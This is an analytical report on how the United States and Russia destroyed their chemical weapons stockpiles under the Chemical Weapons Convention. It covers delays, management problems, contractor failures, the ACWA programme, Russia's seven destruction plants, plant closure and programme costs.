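| Site | Finish planned in 1998 | Finish planned in 2001 | Actual finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aberdeen | December 2004 | March 2008 | 2005 |
| Newport | December 2004 | November 2009 | 2008 |
| Pine Bluff | October 2005 | November 2009 | 2010 |
| Umatilla | June 2005 | January 2011 | 2011 |
| Anniston | November 2005 | May 2011 | 2011 |
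| Tooele | October 2003 | February 2008 | January 2012 |

The 2001 plan added 40 to 68 months to the schedule at each site, and its estimates were fairly accurate except at Tooele. So by sixteen months after the treaty's first small milestone, more than five years before the ten-year deadline, the Pentagon knew it would probably miss that deadline.

Delays continued all the same. By June 2003, GAO found, Anniston was a year behind the new date for starting up, Pine Bluff six months and Umatilla five. The causes were varied:

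- Tooele stopped for about eight months after a worker touched nerve agent during routine maintenance in July 2002. Investigators found that some safety procedures were inadequate and that staff had not followed others.
- Oregon's regulators shut down Umatilla in October 2002 because its furnaces gave off unexpectedly high levels of heavy metals during a test without agent.
- At Anniston a subcontractor ignored the test procedure in the permit, so Alabama rejected the results for one furnace.
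- Local officials at Anniston also wanted better protection for schools and for residents who could not protect themselves. The Pentagon paid for more equipment by taking money from Pine Bluff, which then fell behind by a year.

The Anniston case shows how a delay could spread between unrelated sites. GAO had warned about emergency planning there in 1996 and 2001, so the problem was foreseeable.

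GAO put much of the blame on management. Overall control of the programme had moved between the Pentagon and the Army three times since the mid-1980s, and between two Army offices three times. From December 2001, five people held the same senior Army post in about a year and a half. The programme manager's job was vacant for most of a year, and the person who filled it resigned after four months. One official promised equipment to local officials, and the next did not keep those promises. GAO also found no overall strategy and no working system for spotting risks early. A defence official told its auditors that the programme was run by crisis management.

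It is hard to say how many months of delay the turnover among managers caused. It probably prolonged each dispute with a state or a town, because nobody stayed long enough to settle it, but better managers would still have needed the permits.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon tried to speed up work at the two sites that held only bulk agent. At Aberdeen, it simplified the process and moved the planned finish from 2008 to 2003. The plant was supposed to treat 12 containers a day at its peak but treated only two, because more mustard than expected had hardened inside the containers. After two months it had treated 57 of the 1,815 containers. It still finished well before the original 2008 date.

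By March 2004 the programme had destroyed only about 27 per cent of the stockpile, according to GAO's testimony that year. The pace picked up as more plants opened. GAO's *Chemical Demilitarization* (2007) reports that four incinerators were working considerably faster than the Pentagon's 2005 schedule assumed. GAO now complained that the dates were too cautious to hold anyone to account, and that managers were aiming for March 2017 rather than the treaty's last possible date in 2012. The incinerators had been slow to open, but most ran well once they did. As a group, they beat the 2017 target by five years.

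### How Congress created ACWA

In September 1996, Congress passed a law that changed the plan for the last tenth of the stockpile and created the programme later known as ACWA. Campaigners in Kentucky and Colorado had persuaded their representatives that the Army should look for alternatives to incineration. The law funded tests of at least two alternatives for munitions that still contained explosives. It also froze construction money for Blue Grass and Pueblo until 180 days after the Pentagon reported on the options. To keep the search independent, Congress put it under the Pentagon rather than the Army office that favoured incineration.

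At that point, neutralisation was well understood for agent from a tank, but GAO knew of no method besides incineration that could safely destroy complete munitions. The Army also warned that alternatives might not save money or time, though it thought the public would accept them more readily.

The final A in ACWA, now "Alternatives", originally stood for "Assessment". The programme's task was initially to demonstrate technologies, and Congress did not give it the job of destroying the weapons at both sites until 2002. The Pentagon chose neutralisation for Pueblo that year and for Blue Grass in February 2003, with a different second stage at each site to treat the waste.

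| Step | Pueblo | Blue Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Congress freezes construction money | September 1996 | September 1996 |
| Pentagon chooses a technology | 2002 | February 2003 |
| Main contract | September 2002 | June 2003 |
| Officials declare construction "substantially complete" | December 2012 | July 2015 |
| Destruction begins | September 2016 | June 2019 |
| Last weapon destroyed | 22 June 2023 | 7 July 2023 |

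Pueblo took twenty years to prepare and under seven to destroy its weapons. Blue Grass took almost 23 years to prepare and four to destroy them. The search for a technology lasted about six years at each site, less than a third of the preparation time. The rest went to design, construction and testing.

Money was one reason. In March 2005 the Pentagon lengthened the Blue Grass schedule to reduce its annual spending, according to the encyclopaedia article *Blue Grass Chemical Agent-Destruction Pilot Plant*. Engineers did not finish the last designs until 2010. The plants were also the first of their kind, so ACWA could not copy an earlier plant as the Army had when it copied its incinerators from Johnston Atoll.

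### Poor welds and optimistic dates

Bad work caused some of the delay. The DoD Inspector General's *Chemical Demilitarization–Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives Program* (2018), an audit by the Pentagon's internal watchdog, criticised ACWA for weak supervision of its contractors. When officials declared Pueblo's construction substantially complete, 1,541 tasks remained, and the contractor needed another 574 days to finish them. Blue Grass had 1,120 tasks left, and work on them was still under way almost two years later.

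At Pueblo, the roof of the main processing building leaked repeatedly, and the contractor eventually recoated all of it. An outside auditor chosen by the state of Colorado found faulty welds, and a further check identified 117. At Blue Grass, the contractor relied on a subcontractor's inspections of the welds in the building for its waste reactors, then found that they were also defective. ACWA later abandoned the reactors.

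The contractors kept earning bonuses while they fell behind schedule. Technical performance, including safety, made up 70 per cent of the score for one kind of bonus, while the schedule made up only 15 per cent. The DoD Inspector General also noted that the treaty weakened the government's position. The United States had promised to destroy every weapon, so the Pentagon could hardly cancel the programme for being late, and the contractors must have known this.

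ACWA's managers objected that the audit undervalued safety, noting that the technology was new and that the programme had never had an accident that released agent or exposed anyone to it. That was fair, but by mid-2017 only one of the two plants had handled any agent, and it had been running for less than a year.

Delays raised costs, and rising costs caused further delays. American law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when the unit cost of a major programme rises at least 15 per cent above its approved baseline, and treats a rise of 25 per cent as critical. ACWA breached its cost limits in 2006, 2010 and 2017. The third breach, of 21.6 per cent, followed problems with testing at Pueblo and with the detonation equipment at both sites. Unplanned repairs at Blue Grass used so much money that ACWA stopped building the detonation unit there until it could get more funding.

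By then the 2023 deadline looked doubtful. In June 2017 ACWA forecast that it would finish at Blue Grass in December 2023, but gave itself only a 13 per cent chance of meeting that date. Its forecasts usually used a 50 per cent chance, which would have put the date at June 2024. ACWA also expected that June to finish at Pueblo in March 2022, but the plant stopped in September, and in October its contractor estimated that destruction would last until December 2026.

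### How the programme recovered

Pueblo's main plant restarted in June 2018 and finished three and a half years ahead of the contractor's estimate. Kingston Reif, the Pentagon official, told reporters at a 2023 Department of Defense briefing that five years earlier it had not been clear that the country could meet its commitment. He credited Michael Abaie, who took over ACWA in 2018, with anticipating risks instead of reacting to them, an approach GAO had asked for in 2003.

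Reif was praising a colleague who sat beside him, so his praise warrants some caution. Abaie himself credited Army leaders and other senior Pentagon officials with providing money and support, and described permits as one of the biggest challenges. The results still suggest that good management mattered, because the extra detonation chambers and second routes for difficult munitions helped both sites speed up sharply in the final months.

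### Was the delay worth it?

Those who opposed incineration can argue that they won safer plants and a real say in how the government ran them. Colorado's independent audit, for example, found bad welds that the contractor had missed. Mallory Stewart, a State Department official, told the same briefing that involving local people had lengthened the programme and contributed to its success. Residents helped choose the technology at both sites, which the Army had not allowed in the 1980s.

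It is less clear that the plants were safer than incinerators would have been. Incinerators had destroyed most of the stockpile with very small releases of agent, and Abaie himself said the Army had used them safely. Neither side can cite a comparison of the two methods on the same weapons.

Mauroni argues instead that by 1999 the Army had a sound plan that could have destroyed the whole stockpile by 2007, and that activists in Colorado and Kentucky stopped it by persuading Congress to accept almost anything except incineration. He doubts that most residents cared either way. He worked for the office that ran the programme, but his account of how the last two sites fell behind fits the record well.

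The evidence does not support his claim about 2007. The 1996 law did not stop the incinerators in Alabama, Arkansas, Oregon and Utah, and all four were still burning weapons in 2010. In a 2001 review, the Pentagon itself projected that all four would miss the 2007 deadline. If Congress had never intervened in Kentucky and Colorado, the United States would still have finished late, probably by about five years instead of sixteen. Activists slowed the other incinerators through the permit process, but accidents, failed tests and a schedule with no slack also slowed them.

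Critics have a stronger case about the risk of storage. Miller and Larson count 2,115 leaks from stored American weapons between 1983 and 1996, including 1,312 from M55 rockets, which have thin aluminium casings. The rockets' propellant also becomes less stable with age and could in principle ignite by itself. In 1995 the Army judged the chance of that to be negligible through 2013, but Blue Grass did not destroy its last M55 rocket until 2023.

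The Army thought most of the danger came from outside events such as earthquakes, lightning, tornadoes and plane crashes. A depot faces those risks every year it holds weapons, however well its staff look after them. The worst did not happen, but civic leaders in both states said the worry was always at the back of their minds (DeMillo, Peipert and Lovan, 2023, *US to destroy its last chemical weapons*).

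The campaigners had good reasons to distrust the Army in the 1980s and early 1990s, and they got a more open programme. But they and Congress accepted many extra years of storage in exchange for a reduction in risk that nobody has measured.

### Closing the plants

The work continued after the last weapon was destroyed. A plant that has handled nerve agent or mustard is contaminated, so the operator has to clean it, remove its equipment and demolish it under the same kind of state permits. Closure waste can also count as hazardous, and the National Academies advised ACWA to involve regulators early to avoid delays.

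Decontamination at Blue Grass began a few days after the final rocket was destroyed. Workers went in almost 1,500 times in full protective suits and more than 3,000 times in masks (PEO ACWA, *Blue Grass Main Plant Demolition Begins in Kentucky*, 2026). State officials then confirmed that no agent remained. In December 2025 the Army ended the special controls that apply to sites with chemical agent (Wheaton, *Chemical stockpile destruction milestone leaves lasting legacy*, 2026). Demolition of the main plant started on 15 April 2026. ACWA expects to finish it in 2027 and complete the paperwork in 2028.

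Pueblo is also in closure. PEO ACWA reports that by the end of March 2026 the Army had determined that the plant was free of agent. The Army has deactivated the surrounding depot after 82 years, and the land will eventually go to PuebloPlex, a local redevelopment authority, according to the U.S. Army's *Pueblo Chemical Depot Deactivation Ends 82-Year Legacy*. Closure is due to be complete in fiscal year 2028, according to the encyclopaedia article *Pueblo Chemical Agent-Destruction Pilot Plant*.

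In July 2023 officials had said that closure would take two or three years. It is now likely to take about five.

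## How did Russia start late and finish in 2017?

When Russia ratified the Convention in November 1997, it had about 40,000 tonnes of agent and no destruction plant working or under construction. It opened its first in December 2002, twelve years after the Americans, and still finished before them. Russia started late because it had neither the money nor a settled chain of command. It caught up after 2005, when the federal government paid for plants at all seven depots and the regions had few ways to delay them.

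### Why Russia had destroyed almost nothing by 2002

Russia adopted a destruction programme in 1996, at an estimated cost of roughly $7 billion. Tucker's *Russia's New Plan For Chemical Weapons Destruction* describes three years of inaction after ratification. A financial crisis in August 1998 led Russia to devalue the rouble. The three bodies that shared the programme (the Ministry of Defence, the Ministry of Finance and a presidential committee) were also fighting among themselves. In 2000 Russia spent about $16 million on destruction, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2006), a rate at which the $7 billion programme would have taken more than four centuries.

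Foreign governments did not want to pay much while Russia was paying so little, and Russia complained that they were offering too little. According to the Acronym Institute (2001), Deputy Foreign Minister Grigory Berdennikov told parliament in 2001 that foreign pledges covered only 7 per cent of the estimated cost. He also warned that other countries could use Russia's missed deadlines as a pretext for political pressure.

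The programme's organisation improved before its funding did. In 1999 the government created a civilian body, the Russian Munitions Agency, which took over the programme. Its head, Zinoviy Pak, brought some of the Defence Ministry's senior officers into the agency to reduce the ministry's resistance. American officials told Tucker that the Russian attitude changed completely. In May 2001 President Vladimir Putin set up a State Commission on Chemical Disarmament under Sergei Kiriyenko, a former prime minister, to settle disputes between Moscow and the regions. Spending that year was to rise about sixfold to $105 million, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin said to be behind new effort to destroy chemical weapons*.

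People near the depots had their own demands. Until 1993 the 800 residents of Panovoye did not know that their village stood next to 1.9 million chemical shells, stored at the depot near the town of Shchuch'ye. The authorities later gave every household gas masks. Tucker writes that after decades of official secrecy, residents feared for their health and did not believe reassurances. Russian officials told foreign donors that local authorities would approve plants only in return for better infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention: Issues for Congress* (2003). At Shchuch'ye alone, the housing, water, gas and electricity would cost $300 million to $400 million.

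In July 2001 the government tried to save money by cutting the number of planned plants from seven to three. Trains would carry the shells stored at Kizner more than 500 miles to Shchuch'ye. But the regions of Tatarstan and Bashkortostan had banned chemical weapons from crossing their territory, and the railway needed repairs. In October 2005 the government approved a new plan with a plant at every depot, the choice the US Army had made in the 1980s.

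### When Russia met the first stages

Russia destroyed its less dangerous weapons, the phosgene shells and unfilled munitions, in 2001 and 2002, but it fell behind on its Category 1 weapons. The treaty required it to destroy 1 per cent of them, about 400 tonnes, by April 2000, and it had not begun by then. Pak asked the OPCW to let Russia add those 400 tonnes to the second stage, according to Interfax's *Russia Draws Proposals to Halve Chemical Weapons Destruction Costs*.

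Russia finished destroying the first 1 per cent of its stockpile on 23 April 2003, three years after the original deadline, according to TASS's *OPCW* (2013). It reached 20 per cent in April 2007, five years late and in the month when the original timetable required 100 per cent. It reached 45 per cent on 25 November 2009. Each time it met an extended deadline, according to OPCW's *Report of the Visit by the Chairperson of the Executive Council* (2016).

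The 20 per cent stage was the most impressive. By March 2006, after more than three years of work, Russia had destroyed only 1,158 tonnes, or about 3 per cent, and it had thirteen months to destroy another 6,800 tonnes. Tucker had doubted in 2001 that Russia could reach 20 per cent even by the end of 2007, but it did so eight months before that.

Russia's way of counting destroyed weapons may have helped it finish in 2017. The OPCW delegation learned that Russian plants reported a weapon as destroyed once agent made up less than 0.1 per cent of the liquid from neutralisation and a furnace had heated the casing, even if workers had yet to treat the liquid. In 2003 Russian officials had argued that neutralisation alone met the treaty's definition of destruction. The United States and the OPCW disagreed, according to GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004), because someone could in principle turn the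 liquid back into a weapon.

### The seven plants

The plants opened over a span of eleven years. The tonnages in the table are from GAO, except for Kizner's, which is the OPCW's final figure. Most opening years are from Interfax's *Russia completes scrapping chemical weapons*, and the finishing dates are from the OPCW.

| Plant | Weapons | Agent, tonnes | Opened | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
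| Gorny | Blister agents in tanks | 1,120 | December 2002 | December 2005 |
| Kambarka | Blister agent in tanks | 6,360 | December 2005 | March 2009 |
| Maradykovsky | Nerve agents in bombs and other large munitions | 6,960 | 2006 | Autumn 2015 |
| Leonidovka | Nerve agents in bombs and other large munitions | 6,960 | 2008 | Autumn 2015 |
| Shchuch'ye | Nerve agents in shells and warheads | 5,440 | 2009 | Autumn 2015 |
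| Pochep | Nerve agents in bombs and other large munitions | 7,520 | 2010 | Autumn 2015 |
| Kizner | Nerve agents and lewisite in shells | 5,745 | December 2013 | 27 September 2017 |

Gorny was a pilot plant. Russia constructed the building and Germany supplied about $58 million, mostly for equipment. Germany also helped at Kambarka, because it knew how to destroy blister agents from the Second World War. Both depots kept their agent in tanks of about 80 tonnes each. Some had begun to leak, and the tanks were too dangerous to move.

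The next depots held bombs and spray tanks. Maradykovsky opened first, and Italy committed most of its aid to Pochep. In May 2006 GAO found that only minimal work had begun at Leonidovka, Pochep and Kizner, and thought it would be extremely difficult to finish there by 2012. The work did run past 2012, but Leonidovka was operating two years after the report and Pochep four years after it. The American plants at Pueblo and Blue Grass each took about twenty years to prepare.

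Russia saved some of that time by opening each plant in units, which its officials called trains. One production line could start work while builders finished the next.

The averages below show a large effect on output. They are approximate because they come from running totals reported by GAO, TASS and the OPCW.

| Period | Tonnes destroyed | Average a year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2002 to March 2006 | 1,158 | 350 |
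| March 2006 to April 2007 | 6,800 | 6,300 |
| April 2007 to November 2009 | 10,000 | 3,900 |
| November 2009 to April 2016 | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| April 2016 to September 2017 | 2,826 | 2,000 |

Output peaked early, when only two plants were running, and fell as more opened because more of the remaining agent was in small munitions. Russia destroyed about 4.4 million munitions in all, according to Interfax's *About 4.4 mln chemical munitions destroyed in Russia over 15 years*. Shchuch'ye and Kizner had more than nine-tenths of them but only 28 per cent of the agent. A Kizner shell held about 2.6 kilograms of agent on average. The munitions at the three bomb depots must have averaged roughly 70 kilograms, and a single tank at Kambarka could hold as much agent as 30,000 Kizner shells. The later plants kept output at around 3,000 tonnes a year while the work became more laborious.

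GAO reported that Russia gave large munitions priority because they would help it meet the treaty's percentage targets sooner. This left the weapons easiest to steal until last. Senator Richard Lugar, a leading supporter of American aid, had warned that a thief could carry three of the smallest sarin shells in a briefcase. The Pentagon reduced the risk by paying for better security at Shchuch'ye and Kizner, but the deadlines gave Russia no reason to destroy those shells first.

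### What went wrong at Shchuch'ye

The United States agreed in 1992 to help Russia destroy its chemical weapons. It chose to help at Shchuch'ye because the shells stored there were so portable. The destruction plant there opened in 2009.

The project was already running late in the 1990s. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* found that it had fallen about 18 months behind schedule since October 1997, partly because Russia was slow to provide information about the weapons. At the time, the Pentagon estimated that the plant would cost $750 million and start work in 2006. One purpose of the project was to speed up destruction at other depots, but GAO doubted that it would.

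Congress shared those doubts. Some members saw the weapons as a greater danger to Russia's environment than to American security, and others wanted Russia and its neighbours to pay more. For fiscal year 2000, Congress banned spending on the plant altogether. The following year it agreed to allow funding, but only if the Pentagon could certify that:

- Russia would contribute $25 million a year;
- Russia would use the plant to destroy the nerve agent from its four other depots as well;
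- other countries had promised several years of help with local infrastructure;
- Russia would destroy its former chemical weapons factories at Volgograd and Novocheboksarsk.

Congress also began requiring a practical plan to destroy the whole stockpile. In *Russia Approves New Chemical Weapons Destruction Plan*, Brugger quotes a Russian official who said the plan to move Kizner's shells was a response to these demands.

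The single-site condition made little sense. It was meant to protect an expensive American investment at Shchuch'ye, a depot with only 14 per cent of the stockpile. But Russia had about 32,500 tonnes of nerve agent, and Shchuch'ye could destroy at most 1,700 tonnes a year. GAO calculated that Russia would not finish until 2027 with the plants then open or under construction. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Speeds Chemical Weapon Disposal*, one Russian official complained that the rule set his country up for failure. Russians also pointed out that the United States was building plants at each of its own depots.

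From 2002 President George W. Bush waived the conditions on national security grounds, but Congress had to keep renewing his authority to do so. Construction began in March 2003, two years later than planned. By then the Pentagon expected the plant to cost more than $1 billion and to open in 2009.

The project then ran into trouble with contractors. The Pentagon had hired an American company, Parsons, which gave the building work to Russian firms from a list both governments had approved. The first of these, Magnitostroy, had strong backing from the Russian government. In 2005 it emerged that a senior executive had embezzled millions of dollars, and the company went bankrupt. The plant's control building was due to be finished that November but was only about 36 per cent built.

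The failure left too few firms to compete for the largest job, finishing and equipping Building 101, where machines would drain and neutralise the shells. One bidder withdrew in December 2005. The other, Spetzstroy, asked for $310 million. The Pentagon had budgeted $71 million, and an independent analysis supported Parsons' original estimate of $56 million. After talks failed, Parsons cancelled the tender in March 2006 and started again with a longer list of firms. The delay was costing more than $3 million a month in salaries, rent and transport.

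GAO also criticised the Americans. Parsons' reports on the project left out almost $29 million of actual costs over five months, so managers could not tell how much money remained or when the plant would be ready. The Pentagon accused Parsons of a "lack of urgency" over the bids.

Russian bureaucracy caused further delays. When the government reorganised in 2004, it dissolved the office that exempted imported equipment from tax. Shipments from the United States stopped, and the schedule slipped by three months. A new safety regulator made a surprise inspection in November 2005 and found breaches of rules that the Americans had not known about. Most American staff had visas for only six months, so they had to keep leaving the country to renew them.

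Russia was responsible for the utilities and for a second, nearly identical destruction building. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands helped to equip that building, and Italy contributed to a gas pipeline. By 2005 Russia had installed only one of the three power lines the plant needed. It had run the gas pipeline through the town but had not kept its promise to connect people's homes, and most residents could not afford a connection.

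GAO's account ends in May 2006, before Parsons had found a firm to complete Building 101, so it doesn't cover how the two governments shared the remaining work. The Shchuch'ye plant opened three years later and took more than six years to destroy its stock. The whole programme was supposed to start there, but GAO concluded that the delays had led Russia to begin elsewhere.

### The last shell and the disputed schedule

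Russia destroyed its last declared chemical weapon, a munition filled with VX, at Kizner on 27 September 2017, after Putin gave the order by video link. The OPCW's head, Ahmet Üzümcü, confirmed the same day that Russia had destroyed all 39,967 tonnes of its declared stockpile (OPCW 2017). The Kizner plant alone had processed almost 2,187,000 munitions.

Kremlin.ru's *Chemical disarmament completed in Russia* (2017) records Putin telling the ceremony that Russia had finished ahead of schedule and criticising the United States for postponing its own deadlines. The schedule he meant was one Russia had set for itself. Russia finished ten years and five months after the treaty's original deadline, and more than five years after the last date the treaty allowed.

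Russia set more than one target date for finishing. In 2011 the treaty's members, knowing that Russia would miss the final deadline, told it to finish "in the shortest time possible" and to report progress towards a planned completion date. The first date was 31 December 2015. In April 2014 Üzümcü still expected Russia to meet it, according to Interfax's *Nearly 80% of Russian chemical weapons destroyed* (2014). But the plant at Kizner had opened only in December 2013, which left it two years for a job that took almost four. By 2015 Russia had moved the date to 31 December 2020.

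The third date, 2018, is harder to explain. Mikhail Babich, who by then headed the State Commission, told Putin that Russia's international obligations required it to finish by 31 December 2018, according to iHLS's *Russia Ahead of Schedule in Chemical Weapon Destruction*. But in April 2016, he and other officials had given the OPCW delegation a completion date of late 2020 and planned to be destroying lewisite in 2018 and 2019. The 2018 date was probably a domestic target. It explains why Interfax described the programme as one year ahead of schedule, while Babich claimed three years at the ceremony.

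Babich also said there, incorrectly, that international treaties gave Russia until 2020. In *Ceremony marking the closure of Kizner Chemical Weapons Destruction Facility*, Rao (2017), speaking for the OPCW, said only that Russia had finished before its planned completion date.

Finishing three years early is also less impressive than it sounds. In 2016 Russia planned to finish destroying the nerve agents at Kizner during 2017, and it did. It had set aside the later years mainly for 30,623 shells of lewisite, which needed a separate building. These held 129 tonnes, or about 2 per cent of Kizner's stock. Kizner must have destroyed the lewisite before the last VX, and so before work on the lewisite was due to begin. The officials at the ceremony did not explain how. After missing its target dates of 2007, 2012 and 2015, Russia also had good reason to choose a date it was sure to meet.

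### How Russia's position differed from America's

Only the president could set the completion date for the Russian programme. From 2001 his envoy to the Volga region, where Russia kept four-fifths of its chemical weapons, chaired the commission that dealt with local disputes. American managers, by contrast, had to get permits from eight states.

Russian communities still had some influence, which they used to bargain for investment. Russia spent up to 10 per cent of each plant's cost on local facilities. Babich listed more than 400 residential buildings, 20 schools and kindergartens, 14 hospitals and 640 kilometres of gas pipeline. American communities won a say in the choice of technology, which took much longer to settle than investment did.

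Russia also tested the systems at Kambarka in six to nine months, while the Americans typically needed 16 to 18 months under stricter rules. American officials warned GAO against reading too much into this, since Kambarka had only tanks to empty. Rao said that new and stricter regulations had also delayed destruction in Russia, because it had to modify its plants.

*Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) reports a different explanation from Paul Walker of Green Cross, an environmental group that worked on both programmes. He said that Russia kept its agent in large tanks without explosives, while American weapons had more explosive parts. Only Gorny and Kambarka, which held 19 per cent of Russia's stockpile, kept agent in such tanks. His point about explosives is stronger. At Shchuch'ye, for example, the army stored the shells and most of the warheads separately from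 their bursters, so Russian workers could often skip the step that was most dangerous for Americans dismantling rockets.

A lack of money held Russia back. The 1996 programme had the president's authority but produced nothing for six years. Progress came as the budget rose from $186 million in 2004 to $400 million in 2005 and a planned $640 million in 2006. The 2008 financial crisis then forced parliament to adjust the programme again.

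Foreign help mattered most at the start. By the end of 2003 donors had committed about $585 million in firm contracts, while Russia had spent about $95 million. Over the whole programme, foreign aid covered only about a tenth of the cost. German money enabled Russia to open Gorny in time to meet its first extended deadline. The United States gave far more than Germany but attached conditions, and the plant it paid for opened after three others that Russia had started later or had planned to do without. Central control probably explains why Russia could build quickly once it had funds, but it could not make up for the years it had lost without them.

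### Safety, waste and the empty plants

Babich told Putin that no Russian plant had had an accident. Russian officials also told the OPCW delegation that they monitored the environment around each site and checked the health of workers and nearby residents. These claims come from the people who ran the programme. The delegation was satisfied, but it saw Kizner on a guided tour and could not enter the areas where machines were handling agent. Rao also praised Russia's standards, in a speech at a celebration. None of this is an independent survey of soil, water or health.

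The waste is a more definite problem. Sanders-Zakre reported in 2017 that Russia still had to treat large quantities at Kambarka, Gorny and Shchuch'ye. Under early plans, thousands of steel drums of solidified waste would sit in a concrete bunker at Shchuch'ye, where the water table was high and people drank groundwater. Tucker noted that someone would have to monitor the site continually.

Denis Manturov, the industry minister, said at the ceremony that the government had set aside 5.3 billion roubles in 2018 to restore the plants to a safe condition. He wanted a further clean-up programme from 2019 to 2024 but had not yet secured the money for it.

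Manturov also planned to reuse the buildings. Pochep and Maradykovsky would make medicines and chemicals, and private investors would run Kambarka, Gorny, Shchuch'ye and Leonidovka as treatment centres, which Russia lacked, for hazardous industrial waste. Kizner would make gunpowder and explosives, so that the government could close an old factory in the centre of Kazan. Russia hoped to recover some of what it had spent on the plants in this way, whereas American law required the Army to dismantle its plants.

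## What did destruction cost, and where did the money go?

The United States spent roughly $40 billion destroying its chemical weapons. Russia, with a larger stockpile, probably spent about $10 billion. Both are approximate, because the American figure comes from adding up decades of budgets and the Russian one depends heavily on the exchange rate. The last two American plants provide the best evidence on where the money went. They cost almost the same, although one had five times as much agent to destroy, so most of the cost must have come from having a plant at all.

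### Why the American estimates kept rising

In 1985 the Army expected to destroy the whole stockpile for $1.7 billion, according to GAO. The Congressional Research Service puts that year's estimate at $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion. Later figures were much higher.

| Year | Amount | What it covers | Prices | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.7 billion | Stockpile | Not stated | GAO |
| 1991 | $6.5 billion, up from $3.1 billion | Stockpile | Not stated | GAO |
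| 1997 | $12.4 billion ($2.6 billion spent, $9.8 billion to come) | Stockpile | Not stated | GAO |
| 1997 | $27.6 billion ($3.2 billion spent, $24.4 billion to come) | Stockpile and weapons outside it | Not stated | GAO |
| 2001 review, announced April 2002 | $23.7 billion, up from $13.2 billion | Chemical demilitarisation programme | Not stated | Congressional Research Service |
| Fiscal year 2022 | More than $41.7 billion | Money from Congress since 1986 | 2021 dollars | Arms Control Association |

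Dividing one of these figures by another is misleading because they cover different work. More than half of the $27.6 billion was for finding and digging up old weapons that the Army had buried, possibly at 64 locations. The Army expected that job to last until 2033 and called its estimate a "rough order of magnitude". The estimate for the stockpile alone rose about sevenfold between 1985 and 1997.

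The last figure also differs in kind, because it is the Arms Control Association's sum of everything Congress had appropriated under one budget heading, with each year's amount adjusted for inflation. It includes emergency planning for towns near the depots and probably some work on weapons outside the stockpile. The association had also filed a freedom of information request for an official estimate. In Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile*, John Isaacs of the Council for a Livable World, a disarmament group, put the total at around $40 billion.

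One press claim, that the programme went "2,400 times over budget", is wrong. The cost rose from an original estimate of $1.7 billion to $41.7 billion, about 25 times as much, so the claim probably comes from confusing 2,400 per cent with 2,400 times. The real increase was smaller because of inflation. American consumer prices in 2021 were about two and a half times their 1985 level, so the original estimate was worth about $4.3 billion in 2021 dollars. On that basis the cost rose roughly tenfold.

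Part of the growth came from the Army overestimating how fast its plants could destroy weapons, a mistake it was slow to correct. In 1991 GAO attributed the doubling of the estimate to new requirements, higher wages and material costs, and technical problems. It also warned that the Army still assumed its plants would work almost twice as fast as Johnston Atoll had in its first tests. Slower destruction raises costs because staff must be paid for longer. The Pentagon did not fully adjust its estimates to the results from Johnston Atoll until the 2001 review, which raised the total by 80 per cent.

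The Congressional Research Service also attributes that increase to longer schedules, new environmental rules, weapons in worse condition than expected, higher equipment and labour costs, and more spending on emergency preparedness. It does not say how much each added.

### What the money paid for

Buildings accounted for a small part of the cost. GAO breaks down the money that Congress appropriated from 1988 to 1996:

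| Category | Share |
|---|---|
| Operations and maintenance | 52% |
| Equipment | 31% |
| Construction | 13% |
| Research and development | 4% |

Operations and maintenance included salaries, utilities, engineering support and programme management. The Army had to pay many of these bills every month, whether a plant was destroying weapons or waiting for a permit. Operations and maintenance took a growing share of the budget as more plants neared completion. In the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2004, they made up $1.19 billion of the $1.65 billion for chemical weapons destruction, or 72 per cent.

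The accounts for Pueblo and Blue Grass are less detailed. The Department of Defense's acquisition report for 2022 lists 9 per cent of the cost at Pueblo and 12 per cent at Blue Grass as military construction, and puts everything else, including the destruction work, under research and development.

ACWA's managers expected the main contract at each of its two sites to cost about $5.5 billion by the end, so together the contracts would take about three-quarters of the programme's budget. Both were cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays the contractor's costs and adds a fee. The Blue Grass contract's target price rose from $138 million in 2003, presumably for early design work, to $5.28 billion by the end of 2022.

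Under this arrangement the government carried most of the risk of an overrun. Near the end, Congress let the Pentagon offer bonuses of up to $110 million for finishing the destruction work sooner and more cheaply. ACWA was then receiving about $1 billion a year, so the full bonus would pay for itself if it shortened the work by about six weeks.

### What the last tenth cost

In July 2023 Michael Abaie, the head of ACWA, told reporters that destroying the last tenth of the stockpile had cost "a little over $13.5 billion". He expected closing the plants to cost another $2 billion to $3 billion, according to the Department of Defense's transcript. The total would be about $15.5 billion to $16.5 billion.

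But the two amounts may overlap. Six months earlier, the acquisition report had put the cost of the whole programme at $14.3 billion and said that ACWA had spent 78 per cent of it, or about $11.1 billion. The remaining $3.1 billion had to cover the last months of destruction as well as closure. That is consistent with Abaie's estimate for closure but not with $13.5 billion of spending by July 2023. His $13.5 billion may already include some of the closure costs. The final cost is therefore probably between $14.3 billion and $16.5 billion, unless the slow pace of closure has raised it.

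The weapons at Pueblo and Blue Grass cost far more per ton to destroy than the rest of the US stockpile. By the end of fiscal year 2022, ACWA had spent perhaps $12 billion to $13 billion in 2021 dollars. Subtracting that from the Arms Control Association's total leaves about $29 billion for the other 28,400 US tons, or roughly $1 million a ton. Destruction at Pueblo and Blue Grass averaged nearly $5 million a ton in the same prices, including closure.

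### Why Blue Grass cost five times as much per ton as Pueblo

The Department of Defense's estimates from the end of 2022 give the whole-life cost of each site's project in 2011 dollars, which makes the costs easier to compare.

| | Pueblo | Blue Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | $6.17 billion | $6.61 billion |
| Agent, US tons | 2,613 | 523 |
| Cost per US ton | $2.4 million | $12.6 million |
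| Munitions | About 780,000 | 101,764 |
| Cost per munition | About $7,900 | About $65,000 |

Blue Grass had a fifth as much agent as Pueblo but cost 7 per cent more in total. Nearly all of the gap in cost per ton therefore comes from the difference in tonnage.

The totals were similar because many of the costs were fixed. Each site needed a blast-proof building, robots, a laboratory, air filters, permits and a trained workforce, and each will need to be demolished. A site with a fifth as much agent still needs all of this. It might save money by operating for less time, but both sites spent far longer preparing than operating.

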